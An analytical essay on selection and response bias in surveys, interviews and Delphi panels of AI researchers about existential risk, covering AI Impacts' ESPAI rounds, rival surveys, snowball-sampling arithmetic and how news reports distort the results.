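Grace concedes that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part. They tend to know the survey and like it, and a handful wrote to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But she argues that there aren't many of them. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest.

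The reply is sound. Suppose 40% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, and 80% of those committed respondents were. Then about 35% of the others were concerned. If these specialists were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, they make up under 4% of the people invited, and the true share of concerned researchers is 37%, only three points below the survey's result. Even if every one of the specialists who answered was concerned, removing them all would leave 33% of the remaining respondents concerned.

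Grace also looked at the respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire out of concern about it, and are also unlikely to have heard of AI Impacts. This is her best evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the overall median.

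It doesn't rule out selection among unenthusiastic researchers. Someone who has never read about AI risk can still be a worrier or an optimist by temperament, which may affect whether they accept an invitation to discuss the future. The median can also hide differences between groups because so many people answer exactly 5%. Two groups could both have a median of 5% even if 49% of one and 30% of the other gave a 10% chance or more. Comparing the shares above several thresholds would be a much stricter test, and the public data allow it.

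Some researchers don't answer the surveys because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10% of the nonrespondents, though she doubts that there are so many. Ten percent would be about 1,570 of the 18,459 people with working addresses. If all of them were unconcerned and everybody else resembled the respondents, a survey that found 40% of respondents concerned would imply 37% for the whole group.

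The two effects can also occur together. If specialists were three times as likely to answer and a tenth of the nonrespondents stayed away because they dismiss the danger, the true share would be about 34%. Concerned researchers would then have been 1.3 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones. Both assumptions are generous to the critics, and the ratio is still below 1.5. But nobody has shown that opinion affects participation only in these two ways.

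### Differences between groups

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents to compare response rates across groups. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. The clearest exceptions were women, who responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, at 84%.

Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, so having too few of them should make the survey's results more extreme. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited. If 20% of women and 40% of men were concerned (a hypothetical and very wide gap), the shortage of women would raise the overall share concerned by less than one percentage point.

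People educated in Asia were underrepresented among respondents, which biases the results in the opposite direction because they gave higher estimates of the danger and expected human-level machines sooner. If half the people invited had studied in Asia, and 50% of them were concerned compared with 35% of the others, the survey would understate concern by about one percentage point. With these figures, the two imbalances would roughly cancel.

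Most survey teams don't run a check this good, because looking up thousands of strangers takes work. It covers gender, education and similar traits, but not opinion, and it shows that AI Impacts didn't accidentally survey only one part of the field.

### A rival survey with a different question

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is mainly a criticism of measurement, but researchers who share it may have refused to take part, as Hubert Dreyfus did with Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

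For their own survey, the team collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories. The papers had 165,226 authors. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. They sent two reminders and paid nothing. They used arXiv partly because researchers outside universities post there, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

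AI Impacts gives this survey's response rate as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both are correct, because they count different people.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | about 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | about 2,640 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

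By any of these counts, AI Impacts reached a much larger fraction of its list. Old addresses may explain part of the difference, since someone who posted a paper as a student in 2020 had often moved on by 2024. AI Impacts lists the drop from 5,318 to 4,260 among the survey's weaknesses, but the survey's team explains that they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

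The results seem to contradict ESPAI. Of these researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought the risks greater. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this finding as a corrective to the attention long-term dangers receive.

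Selection can't explain the gap between 3.4% and ESPAI's 38%. If both figures measured the same opinion in the same population, concerned researchers would have to be about 17 times as likely, relative to their colleagues, to end up in ESPAI's sample as in the other. The figures almost certainly differ because the surveys asked different questions. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

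In 2023, AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Respondents in both samples therefore agree about what is most worrying, and the 3.4% does not prove that AI Impacts surveyed an unusually fearful group.

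The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team put 4.0% in a category about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control, and 1.0% in one about humans losing their power to act. Some of those respondents may also have had existential risk in mind. An answer could fall into more than one category, so the three together account for at most 8.4%, and existential risk remains the first worry of only a minority.

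O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Their survey could over-represent researchers who care about social responsibility, just as ESPAI could over-represent those who fear extinction. This bias probably has little effect on the low share of respondents whose main worry is extinction. If such people were two thirds as likely as others to answer, their true share would still be only 5%.

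### The fourth round: 51%

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The summary calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580, after removing nearly a quarter because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The 19,874 addresses presumably include other people invited by mistake who didn't reply, so the response rate among the people AI Impacts meant to invite is uncertain, but it was at least 8%.

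The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 median, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher and 26% were 25% or higher.

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so the median stays at 5% until half of respondents give at least a 10% chance, then jumps to 10%. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the general question gave at least 10%, so that share had to rise by only a few percentage points. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%.

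The pooled figure for the three versions rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%, an increase of around four or five points, which is a little more than random sampling error would usually produce. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds, and the people who stopped answering may have been the less worried ones. If concerned researchers' willingness to respond, relative to that of other researchers, went up by a factor of 1.2, this alone would account for the whole rise. Opinion may also have shifted, since the expected date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042.

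The 2023 survey doesn't establish whether most AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome. Its estimate is 51%, so the tipping ratio is only 1.04, and random sampling error alone, at about 2.5 points either way, could account for the majority.

"About half" is a much safer description of the same result. If it means anything from 40% to 60%, it stays true as long as concerned researchers were between 0.7 and 1.56 times as likely to respond as the others. That range includes nearly all the ratios that seem reasonable for this survey. A journalist who writes "about half" loses very little and could defend the sentence against most criticisms of ESPAI.

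### The missing staff of frontier companies

None of these calculations account for people who were never on the list. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the fourth round under-represents researchers at frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable models. These companies have published less at the six venues in recent years. A researcher who joined one of them in 2021 and hasn't published a paper since would not have been invited, even if they were willing to answer.

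The direction of this coverage error is hard to guess. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

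These statements show that some people at frontier companies are alarmed, but not how many, because an employee who feels relaxed about the technology has no reason to resign in public over it. Coxon was speaking for colleagues whose views nobody had counted. Some evidence suggests that people in the AI industry as a whole are less worried. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and the Pew survey found company experts more optimistic than academics. But most people who work on AI in private companies have never worked on a frontier model.

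Having too few frontier staff on the list probably matters little for claims about AI researchers as a whole. Suppose frontier staff are 6% of the profession but only 2% of the list, and that 70% of them are concerned, compared with 50% of everyone else. Including them in the right proportion would raise the overall share who are concerned by 0.8 points. If only 30% of them were concerned, it would lower that share by the same amount.

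The problem is far more serious when someone uses ESPAI to describe what "the people building advanced AI" believe. With the hypothetical figures above, a survey with 1,580 respondents would include about 32 frontier employees. They would also be unusual among frontier staff, since they still publish at conferences and had the time and permission to answer. For this purpose, a separate survey of frontier staff would be more useful than surveying another thousand conference authors.

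### Claims that survive and claims that don't

The table gives the response ratio at which each claim would become false for the authors AI Impacts invited, assuming that people who hold the opinion in question were more likely to respond.

| Claim about the invited authors | Reported share | Claim fails at a ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| Most give at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome (2024) | 51% | 1.04 |
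| Most give at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes (2023) | 58% | 1.4 |
| Most think good outcomes more likely than bad ones (2023) | 68% | 2.1 |
| Most want more priority for AI safety research (2024) | 72% | 2.6 |
| More than a quarter give at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome (2024) | 51% | 3.1 |
| More than a tenth give at least a 25% chance to an extinction-level outcome (2024) | 26% | 3.2 |

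The claim in the first row is unreliable, and the one in the second is doubtful. The familiar claim that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% belongs with the second row, because it is also about what at least half of researchers answered. If selection bias were as large as Grace's critics might reasonably suppose, the true median could be 3% or 4%, but hardly 0.1%.

The others would need a stronger link between opinion and participation than anyone has found evidence of in ESPAI. The last row calls for a little more caution than its ratio alone would justify, because people who put the chance of extinction at one in four may be more eager to be heard than people who put it at one in ten. Even so, they would have to be more than three times as likely to answer as everyone else. So it is reasonable to say that at least a substantial minority of researchers who publish at these venues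 think AI has a serious chance of ending in disaster, and that most of the same researchers expect it to do more good than harm.

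## Recruiting for interviews and small panels

The AI Impacts surveys show roughly how many conference authors take extinction seriously, but not what those people expect to go wrong or why their colleagues disagree. Researchers study those questions through interviews and small panels, and they rarely choose participants at random. In purposive sampling, they choose people they judge relevant. In convenience sampling, they take whoever is easy to reach, such as colleagues or people who see a post on social media. In snowball sampling, they recruit people whom other participants recommend. A single study can combine all three methods.

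Purposive sampling makes sense when few people could answer the questions. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) used it to survey experts on which of 27 safety measures would reduce large-scale risks from AI. They chose experts for recognised contributions, such as influential publications or leading roles in professional organisations, and aimed for a spread of regions and institutions. Of the 76 who took part, 40.8% worked in academia, 39.5% in nonprofit organisations and 7.9% (six people) in industry.

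Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that industry is under-represented in their panel and that response bias is possible. The under-representation matters because people in industry would have to carry out the measures. Suppose 80% of the other experts but only 40% of those in industry favoured a measure. A panel with the same mix as theirs would report 77% support, while a panel with half its members from industry would report 60%.

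### What interviews can find

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Those who rejected the argument gave quite different reasons. Some thought that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others said that humans don't share one another's goals either, or that a system needn't match its designers' intentions perfectly to be safe. A multiple-choice questionnaire would have missed any reason its designers hadn't thought of.

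Severin Field built on these interviews for the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety concerns from 42 of the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for survey participants to rate. The list could not include objections that none of the interviewees raised, and Field names its shortness as a limitation.

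Counting opinions directly from interviews is much riskier. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Someone could correctly report either that 58% of the researchers accepted the argument or that 61% rejected it.

Interviewers also choose whom to ask each question. Of the 55 people who answered a question about whether they would consider working on the problem, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. But Gates tended to skip this question with people who had dismissed the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. That was reasonable in a conversation, but it means the 24% can't be used as an estimate for all 97 people. If none of the other 42 were interested, the share would be 13%.

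### Conference authors and personal contacts

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates drew 92 of the 97 people at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations. Random selection is unusual for interviews, and it was a much better starting point than a list of contacts. However, Gates could only choose whom to invite at random, and most of those invited never replied. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, which implies more than 1,800 invitations for the 92 interviews.

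The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, though one of its sample questions was about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates thought the low response rate favoured "friendly, sociable people" who had the time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. The resulting bias may be small, since friendliness has no obvious connection with opinions about extinction, but the response rate is too low to rule out even a very large bias.

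The 97 interviewees were mostly young academics. About 90% were men, 38 were doctoral students and 57 worked in the United States. Only two described their field as long-term AI safety, so the sample includes few people from the AI safety community. Three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates had first published 11 of the interviews separately. Six were with conference authors and five with people Gates had informally judged particularly useful to talk to about safety, generally more senior researchers at specific organisations. These five were presumably the ones recruited by recommendation. They make up 45% of the first 11 transcripts but 5% of the full set, so the early transcripts cover a quite different group. Leaving the five out of the full set would change the 58% share who accepted the argument about designers' intentions by about three points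 at most.

The sample shrank again after the interviews, when 83 of the 97 participants agreed to share anonymised transcripts. If the other 14 declined because they had said something controversial, the shared transcripts are less controversial than the full set of interviews.

### A chain of recommendations

Snowball sampling can go much further wrong than this, even if everybody who is recommended agrees to talk. Suppose 30% of a field is concerned about extinction. When an interviewer asks for another name, concerned people name a concerned colleague 90% of the time, and everyone else names a concerned colleague 20% of the time. If p is the chance that the current interviewee is concerned, the chance for the next one is

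0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

Starting from a concerned contact, the first referral has a 90% chance of being concerned. The chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 83% for the second referral and 78% for the third. It keeps falling toward 0.2/0.3, or 67%, the value that another referral would leave unchanged, so it never reaches 30%.

| Number of referrals | Start with a concerned person | Start with an unconcerned person | Start with a mix like the field's |
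|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 49% |
| 3 | 78% | 44% | 54% |
| Many | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Most studies stop long before the mix of people in the chain settles. If the first contact is concerned, everyone names two people, and the interviewer stops after 15 interviews (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), about 12 of the 15 people interviewed will be concerned, compared with four or five in a random sample.

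The share at which the chain settles depends only on how people recommend one another. The 30% isn't in the formula, so the result can't be used to estimate how much of the field is concerned. In this example concerned people are over-represented by a factor of 4.7 ((0.67/0.33) / (0.30/0.70)), far more than the response ratio of 1.5 that seemed a reasonable upper limit for ESPAI. A factor this large is plausible, because an interviewer who asks whom else to talk to about AI risk will mostly get the names of people who work on it, and most of them are worried about it.

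Less lopsided recommendations would help, but slowly. If unconcerned people named a concerned colleague only about 4% of the time, the share of referrals leading to concerned people would eventually settle at the correct 30%. But after ten referrals from a concerned starting contact, the chance of reaching a concerned person would still be 45%, because concerned people would keep referring the interviewer to one another.

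Interviewers often decide they have done enough interviews when new ones stop producing new ideas, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. When interviewees are recruited through a chain of referrals, saturation can come early because friends have read the same essays and had the same arguments. The interviewer may then mistake one circle's opinions for the full range.

### A survey with one fellowship inside it

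Severin Field recruited the 111 participants in his survey in several ways. Most of the people he invited had published machine-learning papers at NeurIPS. He also sent the survey to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he carried out the project. Field emailed 1,090 people, which gives a response rate of about 10%, but he calls this figure uncertain because he can calculate a precise rate only for people who learned of the survey by email.

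Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were AI safety researchers and 8.1% were something else. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. That is plausible, since only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey. The safety researchers' average ratings appear to be based on seven people's answers, because each average is a whole number divided by seven.

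*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares safety researchers with other experts, but its safety group has only seven or eight people, most of them from the author's own fellowship. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, but its size could easily differ among safety researchers elsewhere. The fellows had much less effect on the overall average, which would rise from 3.13 to about 3.3 without them.

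The safety researchers may also explain much of the link between being unfamiliar with AI safety concepts and being unconcerned. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The correlation between knowing this term and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. The safety researchers' agreement with that statement was about 1.4 standard deviations below everybody else's. If we assume that their familiarity with the term was two standard deviations above everybody else's, the gap between these few people and the rest would produce a correlation of about −0.21 on its own, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it they explain.

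Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. He suggests that splitting the results by profession may reduce some of this bias. The split stops a handful of safety researchers from distorting the figures for academics, but neither the split nor weighting the professions differently can correct for academics who ignored the email because they found the subject silly.

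### A panel of 272 and three rounds

In a Delphi study, researchers question the same people several times. Participants see the group's answers and the reasons people gave, without names, before they revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with three rounds in September, October and November 2025.

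The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud and loss of privacy to systems that pursue goals of their own. For 18 of them, the average probability the panel gave for a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments added no further safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These figures aren't comparable to the 3% chance of extinction from the 2022 tournament, because "catastrophe" here includes much smaller events, such as those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

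Saeri and colleagues recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track the results only for the database and the nominations by colleagues, which together produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, a response rate of 20%.

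If all 163 belong to the final 272, the other 109 (40%) came through the public form and the professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw those invitations, so the response rate for the whole panel can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI risk than experts in general. If, hypothetically, 70% of those 109 people were highly concerned, compared with 50% of the other 163, including them would raise the highly concerned share of the panel from 50% to 58%.

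To join the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. University staff met the job requirement only if their position focused on those subjects. Of those who took part, 98.9% had at least two years' experience of AI risk work. This is good evidence that the participants knew the subject, but it also follows almost directly from the entry rules. The rules would have excluded a professor of computer vision who had spent a month on the arguments about AI risk, found them weak and gone back to computer vision. The dispute described earlier is over whether such a person is less informed than the panel or only less self-selected, but the rules exclude them either way.

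People at AI research laboratories could qualify, but of the 227 participants who gave a type of employer, only nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies. Another 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 5% in government. The panel judged that developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators, bear the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. Nine people are too few to show whether staff at frontier AI companies agree.

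Participants then selected themselves a second time, because each estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. 120 people did so for dangerous capabilities, but only 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm was one of five risks for which the probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed sensible, cost-effective precautions, and that estimate comes from just an eighth of the panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. The published 95% interval for the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't account for any of this selection.

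All 272 respondents could answer a separate question about which three risks concerned them most. About 22% chose dangerous capabilities, even though that risk tied for the highest severity rating. Those who left it out didn't necessarily think it unlikely, since they could choose only three risks.

### Why more rounds don't bring in missing views

Repeated rounds let experts see each other's reasons, which can clear up disagreements that arise only because they read a definition differently. A single participant with a good argument can also change many minds, which would never happen in an ordinary survey, but the argument has to come from someone on the panel.

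Suppose 30% of people in a field are concerned about AI risk and put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, while everyone else puts it at 2%. The average for the field is 7.4%. Now suppose an organiser recruits a panel through referrals, and two thirds of its members are concerned. The panel's first-round average is 14%. After each round, every member moves their answer halfway towards the panel's average.

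| Round | Concerned members | Other members | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 11% | 14% |

By the third round, the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 18 points to 4.5, and the organiser can report that experts have moved close to agreement. But the panel's average is still nearly twice the field's. The members who weren't concerned have moved much further than the others because they were in the minority on this panel. They are the majority in the field as a whole, where the same procedure would have pulled everyone towards 7.4%. Real experts don't all move halfway, and in the 2022 tournament four months of discussion hardly brought the groups' estimates closer.

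People can also leave between rounds. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 participants (79%) completed all three rounds, so 58 missed at least one. That loss is respectable for a study that asks for so much work, but someone who learns after one round that most of the panel disagrees with them has less reason to return for the next. For example, if 181 of the 272 had been concerned at the start, and only 20 of the 58 who left were concerned, the concerned share would rise from 67% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can compare the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

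Some sceptics did take part. In the written comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, a few experts argued that current systems have no real goals, or that nobody has yet built tools advanced enough to form them. The other participants could read and weigh these objections. We can't tell from the panel whether such sceptics are as rare among AI experts in general as they were among the 272 participants.

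### When everyone in the room agrees

Interview studies are often much smaller than this panel. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2024, and Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for a 2026 study of automating AI research. Even when all the participants in a study this small agree about something, many others in the field may disagree.

Suppose that 17 out of 17 people share a view. If they were a random sample and all of them replied, the field could still contain a fair number of dissenters whom the interviewer happened to miss. If a share d of the field dissents, the chance of missing all of them in n interviews is (1 − d)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of dissenters that the result leaves reasonably open:

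d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 17 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, up to 16% of the population they were drawn from, or about one in six, could still disagree (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That limit falls to 11% with 25 unanimous interviews and to 5% with 59.

A referral sample doesn't support even this loose figure. In the earlier example, where 70% of the field is unconcerned, the chance that 17 randomly chosen people would all be concerned is less than one in 700 million. But if an interviewer starts with a concerned person and follows a single chain of recommendations, the chance is 0.9^16, or 19%, because each of the 16 referrals has a 90% chance of going to another concerned person. Applying the formula for random samples would then give a maximum of 16% dissent when the true figure is 70%.

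By the same arithmetic, small samples are still good at finding opinions. Seventeen random interviews have an 83% chance of including at least one person with a view that 10% of the field holds, and 97 have a 99% chance of including a view that only 5% hold. One interviewee is enough to put an argument on record, but estimating how many people believe it takes a much larger and more carefully chosen sample.

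Agreement among participants also depends on how the organisers define it. Saeri and colleagues reported consensus on a rating only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly at the median. (Their supplementary material gives the second threshold as 50%.) By this standard, two people can be part of the same consensus even if one calls a group "moderately" vulnerable and the other "highly" vulnerable.

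### Recruiting for disagreement

An interviewer who wants the full range of views should set a quota for each outlook in advance. With 18 interviews, the plan might be six people who put the chance of extinction above 10%, six between 1% and 10%, and six below 1%. A single screening question can sort people into these groups before the interview. Public statements would be a poorer guide, because people who publish their opinions tend to have firmer ones.

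Setting the quotas before sending invitations keeps interviewers from deciding they have heard enough after a dozen conversations with people worried about AI risk. But filling the quotas doesn't guarantee that each side's case is well represented. Six sceptics from the same laboratory may all make the same argument, and an interviewer can fill a quota with people who defend their side badly.

Quotas by outlook also can't show how common each view is. In the example, a third of the sample thinks the chance of extinction is above 10% because the interviewer set that quota. The interviewer can report how this group's reasons differ from those of the other two groups, but not that "a third of experts" think so. Estimating the share of experts who hold each view requires a survey with a suitable sampling frame.

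If the interviewer uses referrals, the chains should start from several people who don't know one another, such as an academic theorist, an engineer at a company, a critic of the AI safety community and a member of it. This removes the dependence on one contact, but the chains still favour people whom everybody recommends. In the table of referrals, even a starting group that matches the field's 30% reaches 54% after three steps. Short chains are therefore better, and one or two referrals from each starting contact may be enough.

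It also helps to end each interview by asking the interviewee to name the best-informed person who disagrees with them. If everyone in the referral example names one colleague in the usual way and one opponent, the chain settles at 52% concerned. That is still far from the true 30%, but having plenty of people on both sides is close to ideal for finding arguments. The interviewer should also look for dissenters outside the chain, for example among people who have written critical reviews or left the field.

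A log of refusals takes little effort to keep. For each invitation, the interviewer records who suggested the person, the person's outlook on AI risk if known, whether they accepted, and any reason they gave for refusing. If 20 concerned and 20 unconcerned people are invited, and 12 of the first group but only 4 of the second accept, the concerned were three times as likely to take part. With such small numbers the ratio is rough, but readers would at least know that the sceptics in the study are the ones who were willing to talk. The reasons for refusing may be as informative as some of the interviews, as Hubert Dreyfus's letter of refusal to Müller and Bostrom was.

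Finally, the report should include a table of who took part. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) included one in *Studying People to Study AI*, their paper on whether research on AI safety and ethics should involve more studies of people. They recruited mainly through one conference, the annual meeting of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and searched for authors in fields that were short of participants. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 who had agreed to talk further. The table gives each interviewee's research area, years of experience, type of employer, role and region. It shows that 14 of the 17 worked in academia and only one in industry, and that 11 were in North America.

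The interviewees closely matched the survey's respondents by research area. Technical researchers, for instance, were 34% of respondents and 35% of interviewees. But Bo and colleagues warn that people who opted into an interview were probably already engaged with the study's subject, research on human beings. Ten of the 17 interviewees had direct or related experience of it. Matching the groups by research area did not match them on their opinions of the subject. In a study of AI risk, the table therefore needs a column giving each interviewee's estimate of the risk before the interview, in broad bands if a precise figure would reveal who they are.

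## How a sample gets reported as what experts think

A table of participants helps only the people who open the study. Most people learn a survey's results from a news story, a talk or a post, and each retelling tends to be shorter than the last. Details about who answered usually disappear early, because a sentence reporting the result still makes sense without them.

### "Half of AI researchers"

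In 2023, talks, podcasts and newspapers spread the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from a single question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI). Some participants were asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%. Mathias Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for Warp News, that 162 people answered the question and 81 of them, exactly half, put the chance at 10% or more.

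Sundin also collected examples of how well-known people repeated the result. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it the main argument of a popular talk. The version on his website kept the part about losing control of AI but left out disempowerment, so it covered only extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark, writing in *Time*, left out the loss of control as well. His wording is closer to a broader question in the same survey, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The median answer to that question was 5% among the 149 people who answered it, so fewer than half can have given 10% or more. In the *New York Times*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of "over 700 top academics". The survey did have 738 participants, but publishing a single conference paper doesn't make someone a top academic, and fewer than a quarter of the participants answered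 the question behind the result.

Speakers often also compared AI to an aeroplane and asked who would board one if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin objects that nobody has yet designed the plane. The comparison also equates conference authors with the people building the most advanced systems, as does the title of a *New York Times* column that AI Impacts lists among the pieces citing the survey, "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us".

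Sundin's rebuttal contains a mistake of its own. He divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts contacted to get a response rate of 4%. But most participants were never asked this question, because AI Impacts, as it explains, sends each question to a random subset of them so that it can ask more questions overall. The survey's response rate was 17%, and using a random subset makes a result less precise but not more biased. For 81 people out of 162, the margin of sampling error is 7.7 points, so the share among all participants could easily be anything from 42% to 58%. Sundin's title also goes too far, since a weak sample can't show that the claim is false.

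In her original post, Grace (2022) reported a better figure, based on 559 answers. Of those respondents, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and another 25% gave it no chance. "Nearly half" would have been a fair summary, but the slogan left out the quarter who answered 0%.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check of the claim. Later ESPAI rounds gave the claim more support than it had when it became famous, so "about half" is now fair for the conference authors who replied, as long as the sentence also mentions permanent loss of control.

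News articles have room for such details. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) told its Hungarian readers how many addresses AI Impacts had written to, the response rate, and which researchers were probably missing. It also explained that the extinction question covered disempowerment and that the data were more than 18 months old.

### Mistakes that make researchers sound calmer

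Some reports of the 2023 survey understated the concern it found. Semafor wrote that a majority thought there was "a 5% chance" of an existential threat, when 58% had given a chance of 5% or more. IFLScience reported the 5% median as the mean, but the mean for the general question was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that 5% of researchers expect a disaster.

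News reports also drop the qualifications from survey results that favour sceptics. Fortune (2025) reported that the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current methods, "appears backed by a majority of academics in the field". The evidence was an AAAI survey in which over three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder reported 475 participants but put "most AI researchers" in its headline. At 75% the tipping ratio is 3, so this majority is fairly safe among the people AAAI reached. Extending it to the whole field assumes that the people AAAI didn't reach think the same way.

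Researchers can overstate their own survey results. A University College London team found that 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The team summarised this finding for RAI UK under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A question about people's greatest worry can't support that title, because someone can be concerned about existential risk and still worry more about something else. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the same survey, four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Those four in ten may have had other dangers in mind, but their answer suggests some concern about AI.

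### The Cybernews survey

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online. The fullest press account is *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Playtech in Romania. In the survey, 39.2% wanted to slow frontier AI development, 15.7% to pause it temporarily and 25.5% to keep its current pace. These percentages fit 102 answers, with 40 people for slowing, 16 for a pause and 26 for no change. The other 20 presumably wanted faster development or had no opinion.

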